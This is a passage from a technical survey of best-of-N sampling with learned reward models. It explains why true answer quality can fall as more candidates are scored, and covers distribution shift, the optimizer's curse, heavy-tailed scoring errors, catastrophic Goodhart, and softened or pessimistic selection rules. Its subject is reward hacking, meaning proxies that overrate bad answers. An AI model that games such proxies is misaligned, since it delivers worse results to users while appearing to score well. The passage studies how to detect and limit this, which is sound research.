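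The gain in accuracy depends a good deal on the strength of the penalty, λ. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% without a penalty, 72.5% with λ at 0.2 and 81.0% with λ at 0.8. The paper gives both 0.2 and 0.8 as the value for the main experiments, but only 0.8 fits their results.

Yu and colleagues also tried having the predictor match the features of a randomly initialized network. The best accuracy at N = 512 was then 74.9%, so the reward model's own features mattered. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture matched its features more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues think these predictors reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers too well, which weakened the warning signal.

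### Other explanations for the gains

The penalty measures how far an answer is from the base model's usual answers, so these results are mainly evidence about winner shift. Yu and colleagues use the base model's answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, but the two can differ a lot. The OpenAssistant reward model predates Llama-3.2, so it can't have learned from that model's answers. An ordinary Llama solution may therefore be quite unfamiliar to the reward model and still get almost no penalty.

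On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty is even less closely linked to the reward model's training data, because it measures how little an answer resembles Llama's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Selecting by the penalty alone still did better than either method that used the reward model. Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone beat the reward model at its best N.

This makes it hard to attribute the gains to removing overestimates. If the penalty alone can be used to find correct answers, it contains its own information about correctness. Adding that information to a poor score would improve selection regardless of what caused the score's errors.

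Part of that information may be about format. The GSM8K prompt told the base model to put its final number after a row of hash marks. For one problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in this format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty filters out wrongly formatted answers, and that on easy problems many of these contain the right number. Comparing the penalty with a plain format check would show how much of the gain comes from format alone.

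The experiment shows that atypical answers tended to be worse than their scores suggested, but not that being atypical caused the inflated scores. Long, rambling answers, for example, could be atypical but overrated because the reward model favours length in all answers, including familiar ones.

The theory that Yu and colleagues offer in support of caution also stops short of explaining a decline. In their simplified model, the true reward depends on certain features of an answer. The reward model judges those features correctly but also responds to irrelevant ones, which represent the unfamiliar directions. All features follow normal distributions. Let a be the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and b the standard deviation of the irrelevant part of the score. The expected true reward of the selected answer, measured from the average answer, is then

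a · a/√(a² + b²) · M_N

where M_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. A perfect scorer would achieve a · M_N. If a and b are equal, best-of-N gets about 71% of the possible gain at every N. But M_N keeps growing, roughly as √(2 log N), so the true reward keeps rising too. Unfamiliar features waste part of the gain in this model and never reverse it. For a decline, the errors on unfamiliar answers must be more extreme than the model allows, or must favour worse answers.

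### Reinforcement learning, where the model itself changes

Researchers have worked out the distribution-shift explanation most fully for reinforcement learning. This method also uses a reward model, but it trains the language model to write high-scoring answers instead of selecting among finished ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses what happens as the language model changes.

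A reward model is trained to fit people's choices between pairs of answers written by the original language model. A reward model of limited size can't match human preferences everywhere, so the fit is a compromise that favours accuracy on answers the original model often writes. As reinforcement learning proceeds, other answers become common and a different compromise would be better. Extra labels for the original model's answers don't help, because they only improve the fit to those answers. The estimate is statistically inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the right value even with unlimited data.

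The argument depends on both the shift and the reward model's inability to match human preferences on every answer. If some setting of its parameters did match them, that setting would be the best fit before and after the language model changed. With enough data, training could find it from the original answers alone.

The proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. Let π₁(y) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and π(y) the probability that the current model does. A comparison between answers y and z gets the weight

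w = π(y) π(z) / (π₁(y) π₁(z))

so comparisons between answers that the current model is likely to write count for more. No new labels are needed. Ackermann and colleagues alternated between retraining the reward model in this way and training the language model further.

The method was tested on summaries of online posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For Pythia 1B, a small open language model, the share of summaries that the judge scored above a reference summary rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 73.6% with two rounds of retraining. For the larger Pythia 6.9B, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four percentage points.

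It is unclear how much of this came from correcting the reward model. Standard training penalizes the language model for moving away from the original model, while the new method penalizes it for moving away from the latest version. In a single run with Pythia 1B, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one round of retraining and 71.7% with two.

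The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary so widely that a few comparisons can dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001. This reduces a ratio of a million between two weights to 1.014. Stronger weighting didn't consistently improve results.

Their two-dimensional toy problem, in which they used the weights without flattening them, is clearer evidence for the mechanism. Under standard training with a very small reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighted retraining, it came close to the maximum in three rounds. More recently, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also attributes growing errors to the language model changing while the reward model stays fixed. Its reward model reads the language model's internal states and updates during training, and the paper reports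 better results than with a fixed reward model.

Much of this doesn't carry over to best-of-N, which never changes the base model. Reinforcement learning can make a model write answers that the original would practically never have produced. With best-of-N, an answer can win only if the base model writes it, so its chance of being returned is at most N times its chance in a single draw. At N = 1,000, an answer that the base model writes once in a million draws has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being returned.

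Moving far from the original model isn't necessarily harmful either. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, at the same average score, human judges found best-of-N and reinforcement learning similar in quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model in KL divergence. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is always optimal for best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning it can give worse results than a less accurate one. So reinforcement learning may fail for reasons that don't apply to best-of-N.

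The mismatch between the answers the reward model learned from and the answers that get used does carry over to best-of-N, where selection alone creates it.

### Few labels among the highest scores

The main objection to the distribution-shift explanation is that a larger N doesn't change the distribution of the candidates. A larger pool contains more strange answers, but also proportionally more ordinary ones, so only the selected answer becomes less typical. If the reward model learned from the base model's own answers, the candidates have the same distribution as its training answers.

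Theory supports the objection. According to Yu and colleagues, Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) find that best-of-N fails when N is large enough, even assuming that the reward model has a small average error on the base model's own answers. In the toy case, for example, the reward model has a mean squared error of only 0.001, yet the answer it scores highest out of 1,000 is worse on average than a single random one.

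Defenders of the distribution-shift explanation can reply that a reward model may be accurate on average and still misjudge rare answers, because few of them are labelled. Suppose annotators in the toy case compare 300 random pairs of the base model's answers. The chance that none of the 600 answers is worthless is 0.999^600, or about 55%. The training data would then contain no example of the answers that cause reward hacking, even though the data came from the base model's own distribution. With 20,000 labelled answers, about 20 would be worthless. That might be enough for the reward model to learn to recognize such answers if they shared a visible feature, but probably not if each was bad in its own way.

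The shortage gets worse as N grows. Gui and colleagues show that selection at a given N depends mostly on about the top 1/N of scores, so the share of the labels that bear on likely winners shrinks as N rises. We can put a number on this by applying the idea of reweighting to best-of-N. To fit the reward model to winners instead of ordinary answers, a labelled answer at rank u would need the weight N u^(N−1). A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample then says that n labelled answers are worth about

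n (2N − 1)/N² ≈ 2n/N

equally weighted ones. At N = 1,000, 20,000 labelled answers are worth about 40. By this measure, winners can be unfamiliar to a reward model that has seen thousands of the base model's answers.

This is a good reply to the claim that distribution shift requires pool shift. But it relies on selection to make rare answers matter, and it doesn't explain why errors on those answers should make results worse. A reward model that put its highest-scoring answers in random order would only make V(N) level off, as in the earlier example.

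An obvious remedy is to label more good answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied training data made in roughly this way. A judge picks the best of a group of G answers, and the data pair it with another answer from the group. In an idealized version where the other answer is a separate random draw, their formulas imply that the learned scores of two answers differ by about

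(G − 1) log(F/F′)

where F and F′ are the true quality ranks of the two answers, between 0 and 1, and no single answer is common. With groups of two, answers at ranks 0.75 and 0.50 differ by 0.41, while answers at ranks 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only 0.009. Even a small estimation error could reverse the order of the best answers. Larger groups widen all the differences, but they also concentrate the data on comparisons with the very best answers and leave fewer comparisons between middling ones.

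Pukdee and colleagues also varied the mix of answer quality in the groups, then measured how many test pairs the trained reward model ranked correctly. Adding more answers from around the 85th percentile of quality lowered this accuracy on safety, mathematics and general-purpose data. On the safety data, adding poor answers helped most. Concentrating labels on good answers can therefore make a reward model less accurate overall.

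That doesn't show whether the extra labels would help best-of-N, because the experiment measured accuracy over all test pairs, not among the highest-scoring answers. The extra answers were also chosen by their target reward, whereas best-of-N goes wrong on poor answers that the learned reward model scores highly. Finding those answers requires training a reward model, running best-of-N with it and labelling the winners. If the base model and test answers stayed the same, and labelling winners reduced the decline much more than labelling the same number of ordinary answers, that would be far stronger evidence for the distribution-shift explanation than the success of a penalty.

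## The case that the selection rule is the cause

Labelling the winners would improve the reward model, but drawing fewer candidates can also avoid the decline, without any new labels. In the toy case, lowering N from 1,000 to 31 raises the expected true reward from 0.37 to 0.94, even though both models stay the same and only the selection pressure changes.

Researchers who blame the selection rule treat this comparison like a controlled experiment. Gui and colleagues call the decline "a regression caused entirely by the selection budget", since it appears when the user samples more candidates and disappears when the user samples fewer. The argument is also practical, because someone who downloads a reward model can rarely correct its errors but can always choose N. Rules other than taking the top score can also choose from much larger pools without a decline, using the same two models.

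### From auctions to the optimizer's curse

The idea that selection itself produces overestimates comes from the study of auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that oil companies tended to overpay for drilling rights because the company that most overestimated the oil usually made the highest bid. This can happen even if the bidders' estimates are right on average. In an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

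In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed a single decision-maker who estimates the values of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. This is closer to best-of-N than an auction, where many people estimate the value of one prize. Smith and Winkler proved that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased.

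The proof is short. Write s_i for the estimate of option i and v_i for its true value, and suppose that each estimate is right on average, whatever the true values are. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then s_w ≥ s_b, because w has the highest estimate, and v_w ≤ v_b, because b has the highest value. Subtracting gives

s_w − v_w ≥ s_b − v_b

The right-hand side is zero on average, because the true values alone determine which option is b. The left-hand side is the overestimation gap. Its average therefore can't be negative, and is positive if the estimates ever put a worse option on top.

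A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so the randomness in best-of-N comes from which answers the program draws. The proof then requires overestimates and underestimates to cancel among answers with the same true reward. The toy case doesn't meet this requirement, because nearly all its answers with a true reward of 0 get a score of 1. The optimizer's curse shows that a gap would appear even without such a systematic error.

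The gap between the chosen option's estimated and true value can grow without the choices getting worse. Suppose all the options are equally good and the estimates contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates then exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average, and the highest of 1,000 by 3.24. The decision-maker gets less than expected but loses nothing, because any other option would have been just as good.

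Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, by a larger fraction if the estimate is less reliable. If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior expectation, this removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the decision-maker picks the same option. The remedy can improve best-of-N only if the program has information about which scores are less reliable.

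### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of the selection rule. They consider any rule with a setting, such as N, where raising the setting increases both the expected score and the KL divergence from the base model. Hacking occurs if, for some threshold, every higher setting gives a lower expected true reward than the threshold itself.

In their main theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", Khalaf and colleagues conclude that V(N) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This is because a small increase in N shifts weight from ranks below e^(−1/N) to ranks above it, and there is only one such crossing point at each N. At N = 64, for example, the top 1.6% of answers gain weight and all the others lose it. Despite its title, the theorem allows steady improvement, which is one of the four shapes described earlier.

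As stated, the theorem covers every bounded true reward, and that is too broad. Suppose that answers are correct if their rank lies between 0.3 and 0.8 or above 0.999, and wrong otherwise. Then

V(N) = 0.8^N − 0.3^N + 1 − 0.999^N

which is 0.50 at N = 1, 0.55 at N = 2, 0.03 at N = 24 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. The curve rises, falls and rises again. The proof goes wrong because it applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The conclusion does hold if the reward-by-rank curve Q turns at most once, since V(N) never has more turning points than Q, as noted earlier.

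Khalaf and colleagues also predict the shape of V(N) from the slope of Q at its two ends. If Q rises at the lowest ranks and falls at the highest, they predict that V(N) rises and then falls. The slope at the highest ranks determines what happens at large N. The slope at the lowest ranks is less reliable for predicting what happens at small N, because the change from one candidate to two depends mostly on the middle of the curve. For example, if Q climbs in a straight line to a peak at u = 0.1 and then declines in a straight line, V(N) falls at N = 2 and keeps falling.

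### Tuning the selection pressure

If V(N) has a peak, the user can stop there. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the peak in a sample of answers with known scores and known true rewards. It converts the scores into ranks and solves

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

which is the condition for a small change in N to have no effect on the expected true reward. In the toy case the solution is about 31. The condition also holds at the bottom of a dip, so in the example with two turns the procedure could return N = 24, about the worst choice available.

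HedgeTune can also tune rules other than best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks candidate i with probability

e^(t s_i) / (e^(t s_1) + … + e^(t s_N))

where t sets how sharply the rule favours high scores. At t = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as t grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Best-of-Poisson still takes the top-scoring candidate, but it sets the number of candidates by drawing from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adding one. This comes very close to the best possible trade-off between expected score and KL divergence. When scores are evenly distributed, its divergence exceeds the minimum for the same expected score by at most 0.007. But this trade-off does not include the true reward. In the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, the true reward under Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell as μ grew, much as it did under best-of-N.

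To test the rules against a known error, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They set the score equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft best-of-N gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N, from around N = 50.

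They also trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, then applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where the true reward peaked and then declined, tuning N or μ let them stop at the peak, and tuning t let soft best-of-N reach the peak without the later decline. Where a reward model's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was t = 0, which ignores the scores.

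Tuning requires true rewards for a sample of answers, and the sample must contain the errors that matter. In the toy case, a sample of 600 answers has a 55% chance of containing no worthless answer. In that case, the estimated curve would keep rising, so HedgeTune would find no threshold.

### How selection multiplies the average error

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much damage heavy selection can do when a reward model's average error is small. It measures that error by ε², the mean squared difference between score and true reward over the base model's answers.

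Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the mean squared error over the selected answers can be at most N times as large, or Nε². The toy case comes close to this limit. Its mean squared error is 0.001 over the base model's ordinary answers, 0.095 over the winners at N = 100, where the limit is 0.1, and 0.63 over the winners at N = 1,000, where the limit is 1. An average error can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error, so the overestimation gap is at most √(Nε²).

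The full bound compares best-of-N with some better model that the user would like to match. Let R be the largest possible true reward. Let C be the coverage, which is the average, over the better model's answers, of how many times likelier each answer is under the better model than under the base model. If the base model is right 10% of the time, and the better model writes only the right answers in the same proportions, C is 10. Once N is at least a constant multiple of C log(R/ε), the expected true reward of best-of-N falls short of the better model's by at most a constant times

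R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

Sampling more candidates shrinks the term with N in the denominator, because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. It also increases the term under the square root, because selection favours the errors more strongly.

With the best choice of N, best-of-N's guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues also show that no rule can guarantee a shortfall much below √(Cε²), which is proportional to ε. Dividing ε by 1,000 would therefore divide the guaranteed shortfall by only 100 for best-of-N, but by 1,000 for a rule that reached this limit.

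These are worst-case results. For any N above a small constant, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which best-of-N loses about √(Nε²), but on many problems it loses less. If the score equals the true reward plus a constant, for example, the bound grows with N even though best-of-N always picks the sample with the highest true reward. In the toy case at N = 10, the bound allows a gap of 0.1, but the actual gap is 0.01.

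Soft best-of-N limits how far selection can multiply the error. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analysed the rule for scores between 0 and 1. A candidate has the greatest advantage when it scores 1 and all its rivals score 0. The rule therefore makes no answer more likely than in a single draw by more than a factor of

N / (1 + (N − 1) e^(−t))

At t = 5 and N = 1,000, this factor is 129 instead of 1,000, and it stays below e^5 (about 148) however large N becomes. Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this factor, so winner shift is limited too.

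They also replace the mean squared error with a measure that depends on how sharply the rule selects:

(1/t) log E[e^(t (r − s)²)]

where r is the true reward, s is the score, and E is the average over the base model's answers. When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary mean squared error. As t grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any single answer. In the toy case it rises from 0.001 near t = 0 to 0.03 at t = 5 and 0.78 at t = 31. A gentle rule can tolerate rare large errors that would ruin a sharp one. In their experiments, Aminian and colleagues found that softening the rule helped most when the reward model was poor.

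### A pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which gives each answer the weight

max(0, (s − c)/γ)

where γ sets the degree of caution and c is a cutoff that makes the average weight equal to 1. Answers that score below c get no weight. Above c, the weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under soft best-of-N it rises exponentially. The program estimates c from the N candidates, then goes through them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

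Under this rule, no answer can become more than about R/γ times as likely as in a single draw, so γ rather than N limits how far selection multiplies the error. With the best γ, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most about √(Cε²), however large N gets, and no rule can guarantee a smaller one. The true reward can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. In large pools, soft best-of-N approaches a rule with exponential weights, and Huang and colleagues note that such a rule can fail to meet this guarantee whatever the value of t.

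The experiments compared the two rules using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, and four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The tests covered GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exams), and MATH, a set of competition problems. Both rules could use up to 8,192 candidates. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base model.

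| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about one point on GSM8K and four to six points on the other tests. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, where best-of-N gave worse answers than the base model and the pessimistic rule prevented this using the same reward model scores.

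The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best γ for each case but held N at 8,192 for best-of-N, although a user who could tune γ could also tune N. On GSM8K, the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of rule. Switching from best-of-N to the pessimistic rule with the OASST reward model raised the result by 6.5 points, while keeping best-of-N and switching from OASST to ArmoRM raised it by 18.7.

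### Why the measure of quality matters

The finding that best-of-N can be suboptimal even with the best N depends on measuring quality by expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by using win rate instead. Win rate is the probability that the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win.

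Sriraman and Block also measure reward-model error differently, as the share of pairs of base-model answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order, again counting ties as half. They argue that this measure suits best-of-N better than mean squared error, which depends on the scale of the scores. It also suits the training data, since most reward models learn from comparisons rather than numerical rewards.

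Write p for the share of misordered pairs. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of the better model's by at most

N · p · log(1/p) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/p)

Here E_M measures how much of the better model's output is out of reach. For each answer that the better model produces more than M times as often as the base model, it counts the probability in excess of M times the base model's, and it adds these amounts up. If the better model writes only the base model's correct answers, in the same proportions, and these make up 10% of the base model's output, E_M is zero when M is 10 or more.

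As before, the part of the bound proportional to N reflects scoring errors, so best-of-N can still fail when N is too large. But Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound on the shortfall that applies to every rule of this kind, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches it up to a logarithmic factor. By this measure, a more complicated rule can't give a fundamentally better guarantee.

The conclusion changes because win rate ignores how much better the winning answer is. Suppose that ordinary answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one answer in 1,000 is worth 100. A rule that always finds the exceptional answer has an expected true reward of 100 and a win rate of almost 100%, while a rule that always returns an ordinary answer worth 0.95 has a win rate of about 95%. The earlier paper's examples that make best-of-N look bad depend on such rare answers, which greatly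 affect expected true reward but barely affect win rate.

If every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures of quality are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-N is close to optimal with a well-chosen N. Their findings differ only for tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as conversation or creative writing. Sriraman and Block show that, for those tasks, a small share of misordered pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected true reward, which limits the favourable verdict on best-of-N.

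Measuring win rate instead of expected true reward doesn't remove the decline either. In the toy case, true rewards are spread almost evenly, so an answer's true reward is nearly equal to the share of the base model's answers it beats. The win rate therefore also peaks near N = 31 and falls to about 37% at N = 1,000.

To prevent the decline, Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant. The program draws N candidates, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. M now sets the selection pressure, and a larger N only makes the cutoff more accurate. The shortfall in win rate is then at most a constant times

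E_M + M · p + 1/N

which no longer grows with N. They also prove that the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues can do much worse than this variant by win rate. Their paper contains no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when users don't need protection against large pools.

The table compares the rules in the toy case, where they all use the same faulty scores. It gives the expected true reward in a very large pool, with settings at or near the best for each rule.

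| Rule | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| Take the top score in the whole pool | 0.00 |
| Take the top score among only 31 candidates | 0.94 |
| Soft best-of-N with t = 33 | 0.94 |
| Pessimistic rule with a cutoff at a score of 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Random choice among the top 5% | 0.96 |

The random choice does best here because the only scoring error is at the very top, where the other rules put the most weight. It would lose this advantage if the scores were accurate at the top and wrong slightly lower down.

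### The objection that selection is harmless when the ranking is right

Critics can reply that the selection rule doesn't need softening if the reward model ranks answers correctly, because a decline requires ranking errors, as shown earlier. Aminian and colleagues accept this even though they recommend a softer rule. Selection pressure alone therefore can't cause reward hacking.

Defenders of the selection-rule explanation can answer that scoring errors aren't enough to cause reward hacking either. At N = 1 the program returns its only candidate whatever the score, so even a reward model that ranked every answer backwards wouldn't change the output. Since every learned reward model makes some errors, knowing that errors are necessary doesn't help the user decide how many candidates to draw.

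A harder problem for this explanation is that changing the rule helps only so much. In the toy case, the best rule in the table reaches an expected true reward of 0.96, while a perfect scorer would bring it close to 1. In the robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues, soft selection helped only modestly. When Gui and colleagues showed the Tulu reward model only the answers, the 1% it scored highest were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer. Picking at random from that top 1% would have been worse than not selecting at all, although gentler selection would still have helped, since accuracy rose until N = 4.

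The right amount of selection pressure also depends on the reward model. If the reward model in the toy case overrated only one answer in 100,000, the best N would be about 316 instead of 31. Drawing 300 candidates would give an expected true reward of 0.74 with the original reward model and 0.99 with the more accurate one.

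## When selecting on imperfect scores lowers true quality

The winner's curse makes scores overstate quality, but this doesn't necessarily lead to worse answers. Suppose the true rewards of a model's answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Quality and error then contribute equally to the scores, so answers with score s have an average true reward of s/2, which still increases with s.

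| N | Expected score | Expected true reward | Overestimation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The selected answer's true reward is only half its score. Between N = 10 and N = 1,000, the gap between the two more than doubles, but so does the true reward. A user who responded to the gap by going back from 1,000 candidates to 10 would lose over half of the benefit of selection.

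The reward model in this example misorders one pair of answers in four, while the one in the toy case misorders only one in 500. Yet true quality declines only in the toy case, because that is the only case where quality falls among the highest scores. Whether that happens depends on how the errors are distributed and how they relate to quality.

### Whether quality or error explains a very high score

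Gui and colleagues analyzed the case where the true reward has an upper limit, as correctness does, and the scoring error is independent of the true reward. In a simple example, half the answers are correct, correct answers have a true reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, and the score is the true reward plus an error. A score of 10 then comes from either a correct answer with an error of 9 or an incorrect answer with an error of 10. The odds that the answer is correct equal the probability density of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10.

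These odds depend on how quickly large errors become rare. The table gives the probability that an answer is correct for three common error distributions, each with its scale parameter set to 1. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
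| 3 | 92.4% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 60.1% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 73.1% | 51.0% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is over 10,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so the answer is almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error about 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is, so the odds never get better than 2.7 to 1. With Student's t errors, an error of 100 is hardly rarer than one of 99, so the score gives almost no information about quality, and the answer is about as likely to be correct as one picked at random.

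The general result uses the rate at which the log of the error density p falls,

ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p(t)

and its limit λ as t grows. The average true reward of the highest-scoring answers approaches

E[R e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)]

where R is the true reward and E is the average over the base model's answers. If λ is infinite, as with normal errors, this is the best possible true reward. If λ is positive and finite, it is a value between the average and the best. If λ is zero, it is the average of a random answer. In the Laplace example λ is 1, which gives e/(1 + e), or 73.1%.

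As N grows, V(N) keeps rising if the errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and eventually falls back to the quality of a random answer if their tails are heavier. With these heavier tails, there is a finite best N if any N does better than a random answer. When half the answers are correct and the errors follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues put the best N at 11. It stays at 11 when the errors are three times as large, because the size of the errors mainly affects how high V(N) peaks, while the N at which it peaks depends on the shape of the tail.

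Heavy-tailed errors eventually erase the gains from selection, even if they are rare. Suppose that nearly all errors are normal, but one in 10,000 comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. Almost all of the highest scores will then belong to answers with one of these rare errors, and V(N) will eventually return to the average. As with the worthless answers in the toy case, these errors matter little until N is large enough for the pool to include some.

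### Catastrophic Goodhart

The distinction between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which also considers true rewards without an upper limit. In one of the paper's models, a program returns a random answer that scores above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true rewards, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward to the base model's level. If the errors have a very light tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

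Both results also hold for best-of-N. The winner's rank u has density N u^(N−1), which increases with u, so best-of-N is equivalent to choosing a threshold at random and returning a random answer above it. As N grows, the thresholds move towards the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues mainly studied reinforcement learning with the usual penalty on KL divergence from the original model. They proved that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can achieve any average score with almost no KL divergence. For example, suppose one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A model that writes such answers once in every 100 draws, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. If the high scores come from errors, the model's answers may be no better than before, and the penalty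 does little to prevent this. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Best-of-N can't concentrate on extreme scores with so little KL divergence, because N alone determines how likely it is to return an answer at each rank.

Gao and colleagues found a clear decline in true quality, which the theory doesn't easily explain. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause a decline, and the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, although the OpenAI reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

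### How soon the decline appears

Gui and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated answers. True rewards were spread evenly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For each type of error, they tried six sizes, which gave correlations of 0.5 to 0.95 between score and true reward. They simulated 20,000 pools for each combination, with N up to 512, and counted a decline only if it was statistically clear.

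The true reward rose throughout when the errors were normal, and it did not clearly decline at any correlation when they were Laplace. When they followed a Student's t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, it declined at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, it kept rising up to N = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually returns to the average. The distance from the average shrinks roughly as N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, so the return at ν = 30 is far too slow to see.

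Smaller errors delayed the decline and made it milder. For the heaviest tail (ν = 2.5), raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32, and the drop between the peak and N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the drop was 0.02.

These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they can't show which kind of error a real reward model makes. Their results also depend on the distribution of true rewards. When Gui and colleagues replaced the bounded rewards with normally distributed ones, the number of combinations with a clear decline fell from 24 of 54 to 17. With normal rewards, some answers are exceptionally good, so more of the very high scores are deserved rather than the result of large errors.

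### When the worst answers have the widest errors

As N grows, scoring errors that are independent of true quality can bring the selected answer back to average quality, but no lower. Best-of-N can do worse than a random choice only if the errors depend on quality. The simplest example is when bad answers have less predictable scores than good ones.

Suppose that errors are normally distributed and right on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers, whose true reward is 1, and 2 for worthless answers, whose true reward is 0. To score 10, a good answer needs an error of nine standard deviations, while a worthless one needs only five. The good answer starts one point ahead, but the wider errors of the worthless answers matter more at high scores. In general, the log density of score s for answers with true reward r is, up to a constant,

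−(s − r)²/(2σ(r)²) − log σ(r)

where σ(r) is the standard deviation of their errors. For very large s, the term in s² dominates, and it depends on r only through σ(r). Gui and colleagues prove that if one level of true reward has wider errors than all the others, V(N) approaches that level. If that level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than a random choice, even though every error is normal and none is biased.

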